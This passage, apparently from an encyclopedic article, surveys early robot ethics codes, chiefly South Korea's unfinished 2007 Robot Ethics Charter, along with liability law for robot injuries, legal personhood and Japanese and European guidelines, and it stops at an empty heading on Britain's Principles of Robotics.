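# Early robot ethics charters and the European proposal for electronic personhood

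## Robots, codes of conduct and legal persons: the background

A robot ethics charter is a public code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots, and it usually carries no penalties. Governments and public bodies began to write such codes in the mid-2000s, when few of the robots they had in mind were on sale. South Korea announced its charter in 2007. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", a legal status under which the robot would be responsible for damage it caused.

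### Robots around 2005

Most working robots of the period were mechanical arms on factory floors. In a press release, *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) estimated that between 848,000 and 1.12 million industrial robots were in operation at the end of 2004, depending on how long robots were assumed to stay in service. Japan had a little under half of the lower figure and South Korea about 51,000. The arms welded, assembled and moved parts, and in Europe about 60% of new ones went to the motor industry. They repeated movements that an engineer had programmed, generally at a distance from anyone but trained staff, and existing workplace safety rules covered them.

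Outside factories, UNECE counted some 25,000 service robots in professional use. Underwater machines were the largest group, and the rest included milking, laboratory and surgical robots. Homes had about 1.2 million robots, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. This was roughly double the figure for a year earlier, which UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) gives as 610,000. Humanoids existed mainly as research and demonstration machines. Honda had unveiled the best-known of them, ASIMO, in 2000. It could walk and climb stairs in demonstrations, but nobody could buy one to provide care at home.

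The growth rate encouraged ministries to hope for more than cleaning and mowing robots, although these were still the only categories in UNECE's projection that about 4.5 million more domestic robots would be sold between 2005 and 2008. According to the Journal of Korean Electronics' *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007), a trade magazine article, the South Korean government wanted 15% of the world robot market by 2013 and expected household robots to lead the way. The same article described the household market as "just cleaning machines", and one of the Korean products it praised was a vacuum cleaner that navigated by barcodes hidden on the floor. The ministry in charge planned its ethical guidelines for a day when intelligent service robots "could become a part of daily life".

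### Asimov's laws and soft law

Officials and journalists had few real machines to draw on, so they borrowed from fiction. The Journal of Korean Electronics expected the Korean charter to follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity as a whole. Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* reproduces its wording.

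Asimov's laws were a plot device, and many of his stories depend on the laws going wrong. An engineer cannot build a robot to follow them without first defining "harm" and "human being" in terms that a sensor can measure and a program can weigh. Lifting a frail patient out of bed, for example, risks injury, but so does leaving the patient there. The laws are even less useful to a court, because they place duties on the robot, and a court needs a human being or a company that it can order to pay.

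A charter addressed to people avoids that last problem, but it may not bind them. Binding law is made up of rules that a court will enforce, such as statutes and regulations. Soft law covers guidelines, codes and resolutions that guide conduct but no court can enforce as such. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, uses "soft law" for guidance from regulators and industry bodies.

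Soft law can still affect court cases. If a hospital never runs the monthly tests of lifting robots that a code recommends, an injured patient cannot sue for breach of the code, but can cite it in an ordinary lawsuit as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. Judges may also adopt a text they find persuasive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which a panel of legal experts issued in July 2026, has no legal force of its own. Yet in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019) the High Court in London adopted the same panel's earlier statement on cryptoassets when it treated Bitcoin as property. That statement addressed a question that litigants were already bringing to court. Courts have fewer chances to adopt a code for household robots that do not yet exist, because no one is suing over them.

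### Who pays when a care robot drops a patient

Suppose a robot lifts patients from bed to chair. A manufacturer built it, a hospital owns it, and a nursing agency operates it with its own staff. The robot's arms open too soon, and a patient falls, breaks her hip and sues all three.

Her claim against the agency, as operator, rests on fault liability, which means the agency must pay for damage only if it was careless or acted with intent. According to the Law Commission, English law requires her to show that the agency owed her a duty of care and broke it, that on the balance of probabilities she would not have fallen but for that breach, and that harm of this sort was reasonably foreseeable. If a nurse ignored the robot's weight limit, the claim is strong. She can make a similar claim against the hospital, as owner, if it skipped the servicing. But if the agency and the hospital both took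 reasonable care, both claims fail. The injured woman then bears the loss, which "typically lies where it falls", according to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the Taskforce's position.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Legislatures tend to reserve it for activities that expose the public to a particular risk, and they place it on whoever owns, uses or operates the source of that risk and benefits from it. Several European countries treat the keepers of motor vehicles this way. If the patient's country had such a rule for care robots, the hospital would owe her compensation once she proved that its robot had injured her, however well it had maintained the machine. In English law, liability without fault generally arises only for defective products, according to the Society for Computers and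 Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

The manufacturer may still be liable under product liability law, which requires producers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without proof of carelessness. The European Union's rules date from a 1985 directive, which was still in force when the Parliament took up robots. The patient must prove her injury, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The producer has several defences, including that the defect resulted from complying with mandatory rules. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the patient has three years to claim from the day she knows of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and the producer's liability ends ten years after the product went on the market. A contract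 cannot reduce the producer's liability to her, and she can still bring claims under national law.

The Law Commission notes that one purpose of these rules is to put the cost on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. The rules help the patient a good deal because she does not have to find out who in the factory was careless. She still has to prove a defect, so in that respect product liability is less strict than the hospital's liability in the previous example.

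In a variant of this case, the robot adjusts its grip by trial and error while it works, and by its eighth month on the ward it lifts patients in a way that no engineer programmed and no manual describes. The agency followed the manual, and the hospital kept the robot serviced. The manufacturer replies that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The patient can fairly answer that a robot capable of learning a dangerous grip was defective from the first day. To prove this, she will probably need an expert witness, who will need data that the manufacturer may protect as a trade secret. Even with the data, the expert may be unable to explain why the arms opened.

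Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argued that responsibility ordinarily follows control. The operating manual specifies what a machine will do, and by accepting it the operator takes over responsibility from the maker. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people who know how to use a candle don't expect it to explode. Machines that learn during use do not fit this division. A neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as numerical weights across many connections, contains no list of rules that anyone could read and correct. A system that learns by trial and error must make errors to improve, so its maker cannot remove them all in advance.

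Matthias's household example is a more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not ask it to. For Matthias, a responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines and so would have to face the gap.

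Matthias's argument is much stronger about blame than about compensation, and he mostly treats the two together. It may well be unfair to blame Sony's engineers for the gallop, but it does not follow that Sony should not pay for the child's treatment, because strict liability has never depended on control over the particular event. Matthias himself says that when a remotely steered vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss, and he names taxes and insurance as ways to spread such costs. He also dismisses statistics about how often a machine performs well as no answer to the question of responsibility, though an insurer would rely mostly on them to set a premium.

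Even fault liability works better than the argument suggests. The Law Commission considers a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although nothing similar happened in extensive tests. Nobody can tell whether the system mistook the child for rubbish. The makers might argue that the accident was unforeseeable, but negligence law does not require them to have foreseen exactly how it would happen, and a machine moving around a home could foreseeably hurt a child. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so broke no duty. If that defence succeeds, the family may recover nothing in negligence. The Commission adds that injuries caused by people do not always give rise to liability either, and that the issue is whether a given gap in liability is acceptable.

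The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce went further in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when running autonomously. That is close to the reverse of what Matthias feared, though it is an opinion about English law that the courts have yet to work out case by case. For compensation, the remaining responsibility gap is a narrower problem of proof. A patient with a good claim in principle may be unable to prove a defect or a careless act when the machine has changed since it was sold.

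### Legal persons

The patient could not have sued the robot, because a robot is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, own assets, and sue or be sued. Adults qualify, and so do infants, who can own a house although they cannot manage it. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that legal systems create and that can differ from one kind of person to another. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it.

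Companies are the everyday example of legal persons, and they have this status for practical reasons. Suppose the robot's manufacturer has 4,000 shareholders. If the company were not a legal person, the patient would have to work out which of them to sue, and the answer might change whenever someone sold shares. Because it is a legal person, she can sue the company itself. The company also owns its assets separately from its shareholders. It can promise those assets to a supplier or a bank, and a shareholder's personal creditors cannot seize its machinery.

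Most companies also have limited liability, which is a separate privilege. If the patient wins €300,000 and the manufacturer has €100,000 and no insurance, she can recover at most €100,000 and cannot claim the shareholders' personal assets. Lawyers call an arrangement a liability shield when it limits victims to the assets of one legal person and protects those behind it. In return for limited liability, English law requires the company to register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts.

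A legal person does not need a mind. A legislature could make a care robot a legal person by statute even if the robot, like a river with legal personhood, could not understand the statute. But someone would have to provide the robot with money, or a patient who won a judgment against it would collect nothing.

Moral status is distinct from legal personhood. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that hurting it wrongs it. Many people think that dogs have moral status, yet most legal systems treat them as property. A company is a legal person, but hardly anyone thinks it has moral status. Human rights are distinct from both, since people hold them simply because they are human. In practice, though, some of these rights extend to companies. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so a company can complain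 to the court in Strasbourg that a state has taken its property. A company cannot marry or vote, however, and a statute that created a new kind of legal person would have to specify which rights came with the status.

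## South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter, 2007 to the present

In 2007, South Korean officials set out to write a public code of conduct covering robots, which they hoped to finish within months. They did not plan to make robots legal persons. A drafting group produced seven short chapters, and in 2008 the National Assembly expressly authorized the government to issue a charter. The government has not done so, and the charter is still a draft. Korean ministries have since published several sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence, and the legislature has passed binding rules for some of the robots that have reached the streets.

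### The announcement and the drafting group

The Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced the charter in March 2007 as part of its effort to build up the robotics industry. According to iTnews' *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter*, it was to cover the development of robotics and its ethical limits, the conduct of users, and standards for reconstructing and destroying robots. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) put public spending on robot research at $80 million a year.

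The charter's expected publication date kept changing. *Robot Ethics Charter Expected* (2007), on the science fiction news site SFScope, gave April, while the New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* gave the end of the year. In May, Reuters reported that the charter would appear online in early June and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks. By August, the expected date was again the end of the year, according to the news report *Scientists draw code of ethics for robotics* (2007).

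Reports also disagreed about who was writing the charter. SFScope and C-Lab's *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) both described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. They count as one source, because SFScope relied on the BBC and C-Lab's text appears to be a copy of the BBC's report. Reuters described a 12-member task force of scientists, doctors and psychologists. The August report gave the same number, added robot developers, and named Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, as the head of the group.

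The figure of twelve for Kim's group is better supported, because Reuters interviewed both Kim and Shim Hak-bong, the chief manager of the ministry's robot team. But the team of five may also have existed. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020), a survey of Korean ethics charters, dates the draft to March 2007, two months before Reuters described the task force. A small group may well have written the first text before a larger one took it over.

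SFScope caused a second confusion by attributing to the Korean draft a line about robots as the "first alien intelligence" that humanity would meet. Published outlines of the Korean chapters contain nothing like it. The line probably comes from a European research network's roadmap, which journalists were covering in the same weeks.

Shim told Reuters that the government would seek a national consensus and define technical and ethical limits for robot development. Kim thought people and robots might be living together within about ten years, and that Koreans would have to change "our system and national mind" for that to happen. He regarded robot ethics as part of human ethics and denied that the charter was meant to hold robotics back.

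Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters he feared that restraints written before anyone had made advanced robots would slow their development. A fellow student, Kim Jae-jin, thought a charter would reassure people whose ideas about the future came from dystopian films.

Robot makers had been asking for government support more than for ethics. The Korean association for intelligent robots had commissioned a study of the law from the lawyer Lee Cheol. His summary of it, *지능형 서비스 로봇* ("Intelligent Service Robots"), called for a special act to promote the industry, sustained help from the whole of government, and the removal or relaxation of laws that stood in the industry's way. It also called for safety rules, because service robots would move around among people and handle their personal data. The Journal of Korean Electronics, published by the electronics industry's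 association, reported the charter in a cheerful article about Korean robots conquering the world market. The passage repeats The New York Sun's wording almost exactly and gives no sign that manufacturers expected the charter to burden them.

The drafters left military robots to separate rules. At the time, South Korea was developing the SGR-A1, an armed sentry for the Demilitarized Zone on the border with North Korea. Hwang and Park date the start of its development to 2006 and its unveiling to 2007, and they class it as a lethal autonomous weapon. The technology site Engadget put both projects into one headline, *S.Korean robots to get ethics... and a gun*. Hwang and Park find the contrast ironic and suggest that it was possible because ethics charters are not compulsory. A simpler explanation for the 2007 charter is that the drafters had excluded military robots, so even a compulsory charter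 would not have covered the sentry.

### The seven chapters

The fullest outline of the draft is in *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안* ("Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot"), a 2011 paper by Joo Il-Yeob, a professor of police and security studies at Joongbu University. The draft's seven chapters translate roughly as follows.

| Chapter | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | To confirm human-centred ethical norms so that humans and robots can coexist and prosper together |
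| 2. Common principles | Humans and robots uphold the dignity of life, and the ethics of information and engineering, towards each other |
| 3. Human ethics | People who make and use robots must always judge and decide in a good way |
| 4. Robot ethics | Robots obey human commands as friends, helpers and partners, and must not injure humans |
| 5. Manufacturers | Makers build robots that protect human dignity, and have duties to recycle robots and protect information |
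| 6. Users | Users respect robots as friends of humans, and must not illegally modify or misuse them |
| 7. Implementation | National and local governments take effective measures to realise the charter's spirit |

Chapter 4 condenses Asimov's first two laws and, like them, places the duty on the robot. The other chapters are mostly addressed to people, but chapter 2 makes the dignity of life mutual between humans and robots, which seems to imply that a robot has a life with dignity. Under chapter 6, a user should respect a robot as a friend, but the user may also switch it off, sell it or send it for recycling under chapter 5.

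If a care robot drops a patient, her lawyer could cite the charter as evidence of how a careful hospital behaves, but would find little in it to use. A hospital that skipped servicing the robot has perhaps failed to "decide in a good way", but a judge could conclude that without the charter, and the phrase gives no servicing interval, load limit or test. The ban on illegal modification applies only if another law makes the modification illegal. The manufacturer's duty to protect information is the most usable provision in the draft, but the outline does not specify which information, for how long, or against whom.

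Hwang and Park compared the draft with six later Korean texts under fourteen headings. They found provisions in the 2007 draft for five of them:

- respect for human dignity, in chapters 2 and 5;
- the ethical use of data, in the same two chapters;
- ultimate human control, in chapter 4;
- limits on the purposes for which people may use the technology, also in chapter 4;
- a clear division of responsibility, in chapter 7.

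They found nothing on malfunctions, discrimination, explaining a system's decisions, or monitoring a product after sale. The omission of malfunctions is the most surprising, because the code was written for machines meant to work in kitchens and sickrooms.

Hwang and Park give the charter too much credit on two of the five, responsibility and human control. Chapter 7 tells public authorities to carry out the charter but does not divide responsibility for damage among the maker, the owner and the operator. In chapter 4, human control consists of the robot's obedience. People most need control when a robot has stopped obeying, and then they need something like the emergency off switch that the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, a private body, called for in its 2019 charter.

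Joo had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the draft was written too much from the human side, and that a charter should consider the robot's own position, including a right to life, property rights and punishment for crimes. A 2017 bill on robot personality took up a related idea. One of Joo's reasons was a Japanese robot dog that sometimes failed to respond. Children hit it and parents organised a boycott. Joo warned that a dog with real animal intelligence might get angry and attack.

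Judging by his own figures, worker safety seems a more urgent subject. Industrial robots killed 11 people in South Korea between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. The accidents he describes are much alike. A part jams or a machine stops, a worker steps inside the robot's working area without cutting the power, and the arm moves. Guards, safety mats and power cut-offs can prevent such deaths in a way that respecting the robot as a friend cannot.

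The ministry was writing practical rules at the same time. It issued two national standards on the safe design of service robots in 2006. In early 2008 it added five more, on electrical safety, resistance to loads, resistance to drops and twisting, automatic charging, and the robot's shape. The standard on shape covers sharp edges and gaps that could trap part of a child's or an elderly person's body. Joo considered these standards inadequate because they dealt with physical hazards and could not prevent a robot from doing deliberate harm. But engineers can test for physical hazards by measuring a gap or dropping a robot from a set height. The ministry finished the standards within two years, while the charter made no progress.

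### The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008

The National Assembly gave Lee's clients much of what they had wanted in the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, which the government promulgated on 28 March 2008. The Act is meant to raise citizens' quality of life and help the economy by developing the robot industry. Its original provisions created investment companies that had to put at least half their capital into robot businesses. They also allowed the minister to designate "robotlands", areas with exhibition halls and other facilities for showing and using robots. One of the Act's roughly fifty articles covers the charter.

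Article 2 defines an intelligent robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, judges the situation and "moves voluntarily". A vacuum cleaner that steers by reading barcodes on the floor arguably qualifies. A welding arm that repeats a fixed movement without sensing anything does not, at least on a plain reading, though Joo believed that with current technology every kind of robot could fall into the category. No computer program without a body qualifies, an exclusion that became important later.

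The same article defines the charter as a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots". Its aims are to prevent harms such as the destruction of social order and to ensure that robots improve human life. The legislature thus settled that the code applied to people, which the drafters had left unclear. Chapter 4 of the draft did not fit this definition because it gave duties to robots, and these would have had to become duties for designers.

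Under Article 18 the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter, so a minister who never issues one breaks no law. But the government "shall" make a basic plan for robots every five years, each plan "shall" include matters concerning the practice of the charter, and the government "shall" also prepare measures to spread it. Taken literally, the Act requires ministers to plan how to put the charter into practice even if they never issue it. Article 18 contains no penalty for a manufacturer or user who ignores the charter, so it would still have been soft law after promulgation.

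According to Joo, a decree in force at the end of 2010 required the charter to set out the direction in which robot technology should ethically develop, along with values and conduct guidelines for developing, making and using robots. The minister had to consult the other ministries concerned and companies or organisations connected with intelligent robots before issuing the charter, and then publish it without delay. The decree did not require him to consult consumers, patients or care workers, though he could.

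The wording of Article 18 that Joo quoted in 2011 gives the government the same discretion as the English text with amendments up to 2016. The article on the charter also remains in the October 2025 version of the Act, now under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025). Other parts of the Act have been removed. The legislature repealed a group of articles on promoting robot products in 2016, and the entire chapter on investment companies has since been dropped. The current decree, also under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), has an article on the charter's content and another on the composition of a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee. South Korea therefore has legal provisions for a robot ethics committee and for the content and publication of a charter, but it has no charter.

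### The postponement

The decision to wait came early. In 2008 the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, which had taken over from the commerce ministry, held the country's first workshop on the ethics of intelligent robots, in Seoul. According to Joo, the participants agreed that the industry needed research on robot ethics if it was to keep growing, and that the government should balance technology and ethics. But they concluded that expert research and social agreement had to come first on several points:

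- whether a robot is simply a machine that people make and use, or a new species;
- how a robot charter would relate to other human norms;
- how to take account of different religions, cultures and social classes;
- how far to treat a robot as human, and whether it can have moral standing.

The ministry then moved the charter to the medium and long term, to be handled through the five-year plans.

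This is the best evidence of why the government stopped, since it comes from the process itself, but it is a weak reason for stopping. A code for the people who make and use robots does not depend on whether a robot is a new species. The government can tell a manufacturer to protect the recordings that a home robot makes, or tell a nursing home to train its staff, without settling the robot's moral standing. The participants faced those questions because the draft included ethical duties for robots and a request that users treat them as friends. Removing chapter 4 and half of chapters 2 and 6 would have been quicker than waiting for philosophers and religious leaders to agree.

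Joo, writing three years later, gave two further reasons: Korea had not reached a national or social consensus, and the draft was too weak in content and regulation to guarantee safety. He still wanted the government to hurry, because other countries were paying attention to the draft and he thought South Korea could lead the writing of an international charter if it finished its own first. He also called for binding safety provisions in the Act. If a charter could not guarantee safety, as he feared, these provisions were the more important part of his proposal.

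Public pressure might have overcome the doubts, but there was little of it. The great majority of Korean robots worked in factories, out of the public's sight, and few voters had a robot at home that could injure a relative or record a private conversation. Ministers therefore had little political incentive to issue the charter.

### The 2018 revision and the "2012 charter"

The Act was due to expire in 2018, ten years after its enactment, and Article 18 would have expired with it. A group of Korean scholars saw a last opportunity, because the government was then promoting the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for the spread of AI and connected machines. They revised the 2007 draft, released the new version in 2018 and pressed for its adoption. Choi and colleagues presented the work in 2019 at ICRES, a conference on robot ethics and standards. The legislature extended the Act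 to 30 June 2028, but the government adopted neither version of the charter, and as of 2024 it had no formal plan to adopt either.

An English text headed "South Korean Robot Ethics Charter 2012" also circulates online, and readers can easily mistake it for the finished charter. Its authorship is unknown and there is no evidence that a Korean ministry issued it, so it is not a reliable source for Korean policy. Hwang and Park counted seven Korean documents that they could classify as AI ethics charters. The first is the draft of March 2007, and the next is a charter that the internet company Kakao published in January 2018. Scholars were still campaigning in 2018 for the adoption of the 2007 draft, which would be unlikely if the government had issued a charter in 2012.

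### From robots to artificial intelligence

By 2018 the subject had largely moved to other ministries, and from robots to artificial intelligence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the British company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game go. Millions of Koreans care about go, and the match did more to put machine intelligence on the political agenda than a decade of robot policy. Because AlphaGo had no body, it was not an intelligent robot under Article 2 of the Robots Act, and a charter under Article 18 would not have applied to its makers.

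The Ministry of Science and ICT and the National Information Society Agency issued ethical guidelines for an "intelligent information society" in June 2018. Their four main principles were publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency, and they applied to developers, providers and users. The guidelines were not based on Article 18, and the robot charter was the responsibility of a different ministry, the industry ministry. That ministry could still have issued its own text, but it would have had to explain what a robot charter added to the guidelines.

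In December 2019 the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport published ethical guidelines for self-driving cars, with 29 articles in six chapters. Cars that drive themselves under some conditions were due to become available in July 2020. Hwang and Park note that these guidelines were more specific about who is responsible after an accident than the other Korean texts were, and they connect this with the coming launch. The ministry knew roughly what the cars would do, on which roads and when, whereas Kim's group in 2007 had to write for a household robot whose abilities nobody could describe.

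On 23 December 2020 the government issued AI ethics standards on behalf of all its ministries. The standards set out three basic principles and ten requirements but were not binding. The government said it wanted industry to regulate itself and did not want to burden companies or constrain research. Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, launched the same month and drew hundreds of thousands of users. It soon made offensive remarks about women and minorities and disclosed personal data. In April 2021 the privacy authority ordered corrective measures and fined the developer, ScatterLab. It acted under the existing Personal Information Protection Act, which carries penalties, and could not have enforced the new ethics standards.

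South Korea now also has a general AI statute, the AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Act requires a basic plan for AI that covers the spread of AI ethics, according to a summary in the Vietnamese legal journal Pháp luật và Phát triển. The Robots Act of 2008 similarly provided for five-year plans and a charter. This time, the government issued the ethical principles on 21 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect.

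The South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) ("AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea") are based on Article 27 of the Framework Act. They are not binding and do not replace any statute. They set out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles for putting them into practice: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Unlike Asimov, who ranked his laws, the government declined to rank its principles and leaves the people concerned to balance them in each case.

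The most important change from the 2007 draft is who has duties. The principles apply to "AI actors", defined as individuals and organisations, so a robot cannot be one. They do not require anyone to respect a machine as a friend, and the government warns users against relying on AI too much. The principles also replace the demand for obedience in the draft's chapter 4 with tasks for people. Providers define what a system may do and, where necessary, supply a means of checking, limiting or stopping it, and users intervene when they need to.

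Accountability also comes with specific duties this time. The actors are to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and ensure that the injured person gets effective redress. An explanatory annex asks providers to divide their roles clearly to avoid gaps in responsibility, and it asks users not to shift their own responsibility onto the AI. Public bodies are not to use procurement or outsourcing to pass their responsibility to someone else, which could apply to a public hospital that hires an agency to run its lifting robots.

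The 2026 text is a much better guide to conduct than the 2007 draft, but the patient still could not base a lawsuit on the principles. The annex rules out any reading that would add new duties, and the amount of her compensation would depend on ordinary liability law and on whether anyone was insured.

### Binding rules for robots on the street

Parts of the Robots Act unrelated to the charter did acquire rules with practical consequences for an injured person. One amendment set operating conditions for outdoor mobile robots, such as delivery and surveillance robots. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act* records it as in force from 17 November 2023. The current Act has articles on certifying that these robots operate safely, revoking a certificate, and the obligation to buy insurance. A separate article provides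 for a liability scheme for damage that intelligent robots cause, and the decree defines the scope of its cover.

These provisions require little moral philosophy. A delivery robot on a pavement can hit a pedestrian, who will want compensation from someone able to pay. Certification should make collisions less likely, and compulsory insurance makes payment more likely, whether people regard the robot as a tool or a new species. The legislature could write such rules because it was dealing with a specific machine, in a specific place, with an obvious kind of accident to address.

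The ministry's fourth five-year plan for robots, from January 2024, is similarly practical. The law firm Hwawoo (화우, 2024) lists the plan's main tasks as strengthening core competitiveness, expanding the use of Korean robots across the market, creating a friendlier environment for advanced robots, and building a support system that brings together ministries and private companies. The list does not include the charter, although the Act as it stood in 2016 required every plan to address how to implement it.

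The government could still issue a robot ethics charter. Since August 2026, any charter would have to build on the general AI principles, which serve as the foundation for ethical standards in particular fields. It might usefully add the guidance those principles lack on machines that lift, carry and collide with people. The government's power to issue a charter will lapse on 30 June 2028 unless the legislature extends the Robots Act again.

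## Robot guidelines in Japan, Europe and Britain, 2004 to 2016

Between 2004 and 2011, four groups each published a non-binding text on how people should develop and use robots: the organisers of a Japanese robot fair, a European research network, Japan's economy ministry, and a group of British experts, most of them academics. All four finished, whereas the Korean drafters did not finish their charter. It probably helped that each of the four attempted less. Engineers now have two technical standards that cover many of the same topics, and the British text shaped one of them.

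### The Fukuoka declaration

The organisers of the International Robot Fair in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration on 25 February 2004. It begins with three expectations: next-generation robots will be partners that coexist with people, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The rest is about creating a market, for which the organisers wanted special zones for testing robots, standards that would make the public readier to accept them, purchases by public bodies, and support for small companies entering the business.

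The declaration's three expectations are predictions about robots, and it contains no duty that a manufacturer could breach. If a robot drops a patient, that only shows a prediction was wrong. The declaration is better read as industrial policy with a hopeful preamble. The Korean draft of 2007 also described robots as partners, but no later code or standard is known to build on the declaration.

### The European roadmap

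A few weeks before the fair, roboticists and scholars from the humanities had met for two days at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, Italy. The chair, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, called their subject "roboethics", which he intended as the name of a new branch of applied ethics. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), he recalls that the word appeared in no encyclopedia and that a Google search did not find it. In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, written after the meeting, Veruggio explained that he wanted roboticists to face the consequences of their research sooner than nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists, who had all had to do so under outside pressure.

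The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded the next step, a meeting of experts in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. Veruggio's School of Robotics coordinated the resulting document. The July 2006 version, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), is 42 pages long and marked "restricted circulation". The network published a roadmap openly in 2007.

The roadmap is a classified list of problems for researchers to work on. As Veruggio (2008) explains in *Roboethics*, it identifies the most urgent ethical problems in each of the main fields in which people use robots and leaves deeper treatment to later studies. A team working on a robot that lifts patients could use such a list to identify questions such as who is responsible for a fall or what happens to the recordings the robot makes, but the list does not give manufacturers an acceptable failure rate for the robot's arms.

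The group looked only about ten years ahead and set aside questions about robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. This was sensible, since such questions later helped to stall the Korean charter.

In *Model behaviour*, published in The Engineer in 2007, Veruggio expected the Korean charter to be a medium- or long-term study, "because a charter should comprise answers to questions", and roboethicists were still working out what the questions were. The charter was delayed, as he expected, although the safety standards that the Korean ministry was issuing in the same years show that some questions already had answers.

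The roadmap's most lasting product is probably the word "roboethics", which researchers still use. No standard or statute is known to derive from the roadmap, which was a list of open problems and unlikely to become either.

### Japan's safety guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry started from the practical question of how to bring service robots to market safely. In May 2006, *ロボット政策研究会 報告書* ("Report of the Robot Policy Study Group") called for guidelines on the safety of next-generation robots. The group assumed that a robot worth introducing has some benefit. It said the maker should then remove as much risk as possible at the design stage and add protective measures, such as safeguards against malfunction, for the risk that remains. The group left product liability for further study based on actual cases, and wanted a centre to collect and analyse accident reports.

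Ministry officials described the planned guidelines to the press the same month. According to The Japan Times' *Robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006), manufacturers would have to fit enough sensors to keep robots from running into people, use soft, light materials in case they did, and install emergency shut-off buttons. The newspaper attributed the demand for guidelines to Japan's shrinking population, which was expected to leave nursing, security and cleaning short of workers.

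A draft followed in spring 2007. The news report *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007) introduced it as a way to keep robots "on their best behavior", but the passages it quoted were about engineering. The draft defined risk as how often a danger occurs combined with how serious it is. It provided for recording injuries and called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to work out stricter measures. The ministry completed the guidelines later that year.

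Some invented figures illustrate the definition of risk. Suppose a hospital's robot performs 20,000 lifts a year. It pinches a patient's skin once in 2,000 lifts, causing ten minor injuries a year. Its arms open too soon once in 400,000 lifts, so the hospital can expect one fall every twenty years, but that fall may break a hip. If the manufacturer considered only frequency, it would pad the arms and do nothing about falls. Because severity counts too, it must also guard against falls, perhaps with a mechanical latch that keeps the arms closed when the power fails.

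If the latch cuts the rate to one fall in four million lifts, this hospital will probably never have one. But 500 such hospitals would perform ten million lifts a year, and two or three patients would still fall annually. The method shows the manufacturer where to focus its effort, but somebody still has to decide whether two or three falls are acceptable. It also depends on knowing the rates, and there are hardly any data for a robot that nobody has yet sold, which is a good reason to log injuries from the start.

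The ministry kept to this approach in September 2010 slides from its industrial machinery division, *ロボットと共存する安全安心な社会システムの構築に向けて* ("Towards a safe and secure social system that coexists with robots"). The slides sort service robots by how closely they touch people, how autonomously they act, and how far their makers can know in advance who will be near them. A robot that transfers patients from bed scores high on contact and low on the other two. A cleaning or guide robot touches people less but is much more autonomous. Safety engineers can use the classification to decide what to test, but it does not consider the robot's moral standing.

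More than a decade later, Japanese safety guidance for people who run collaborative robots in food factories still cited the guidelines as a statement of the basic approach.

### Britain's Principles of Robotics

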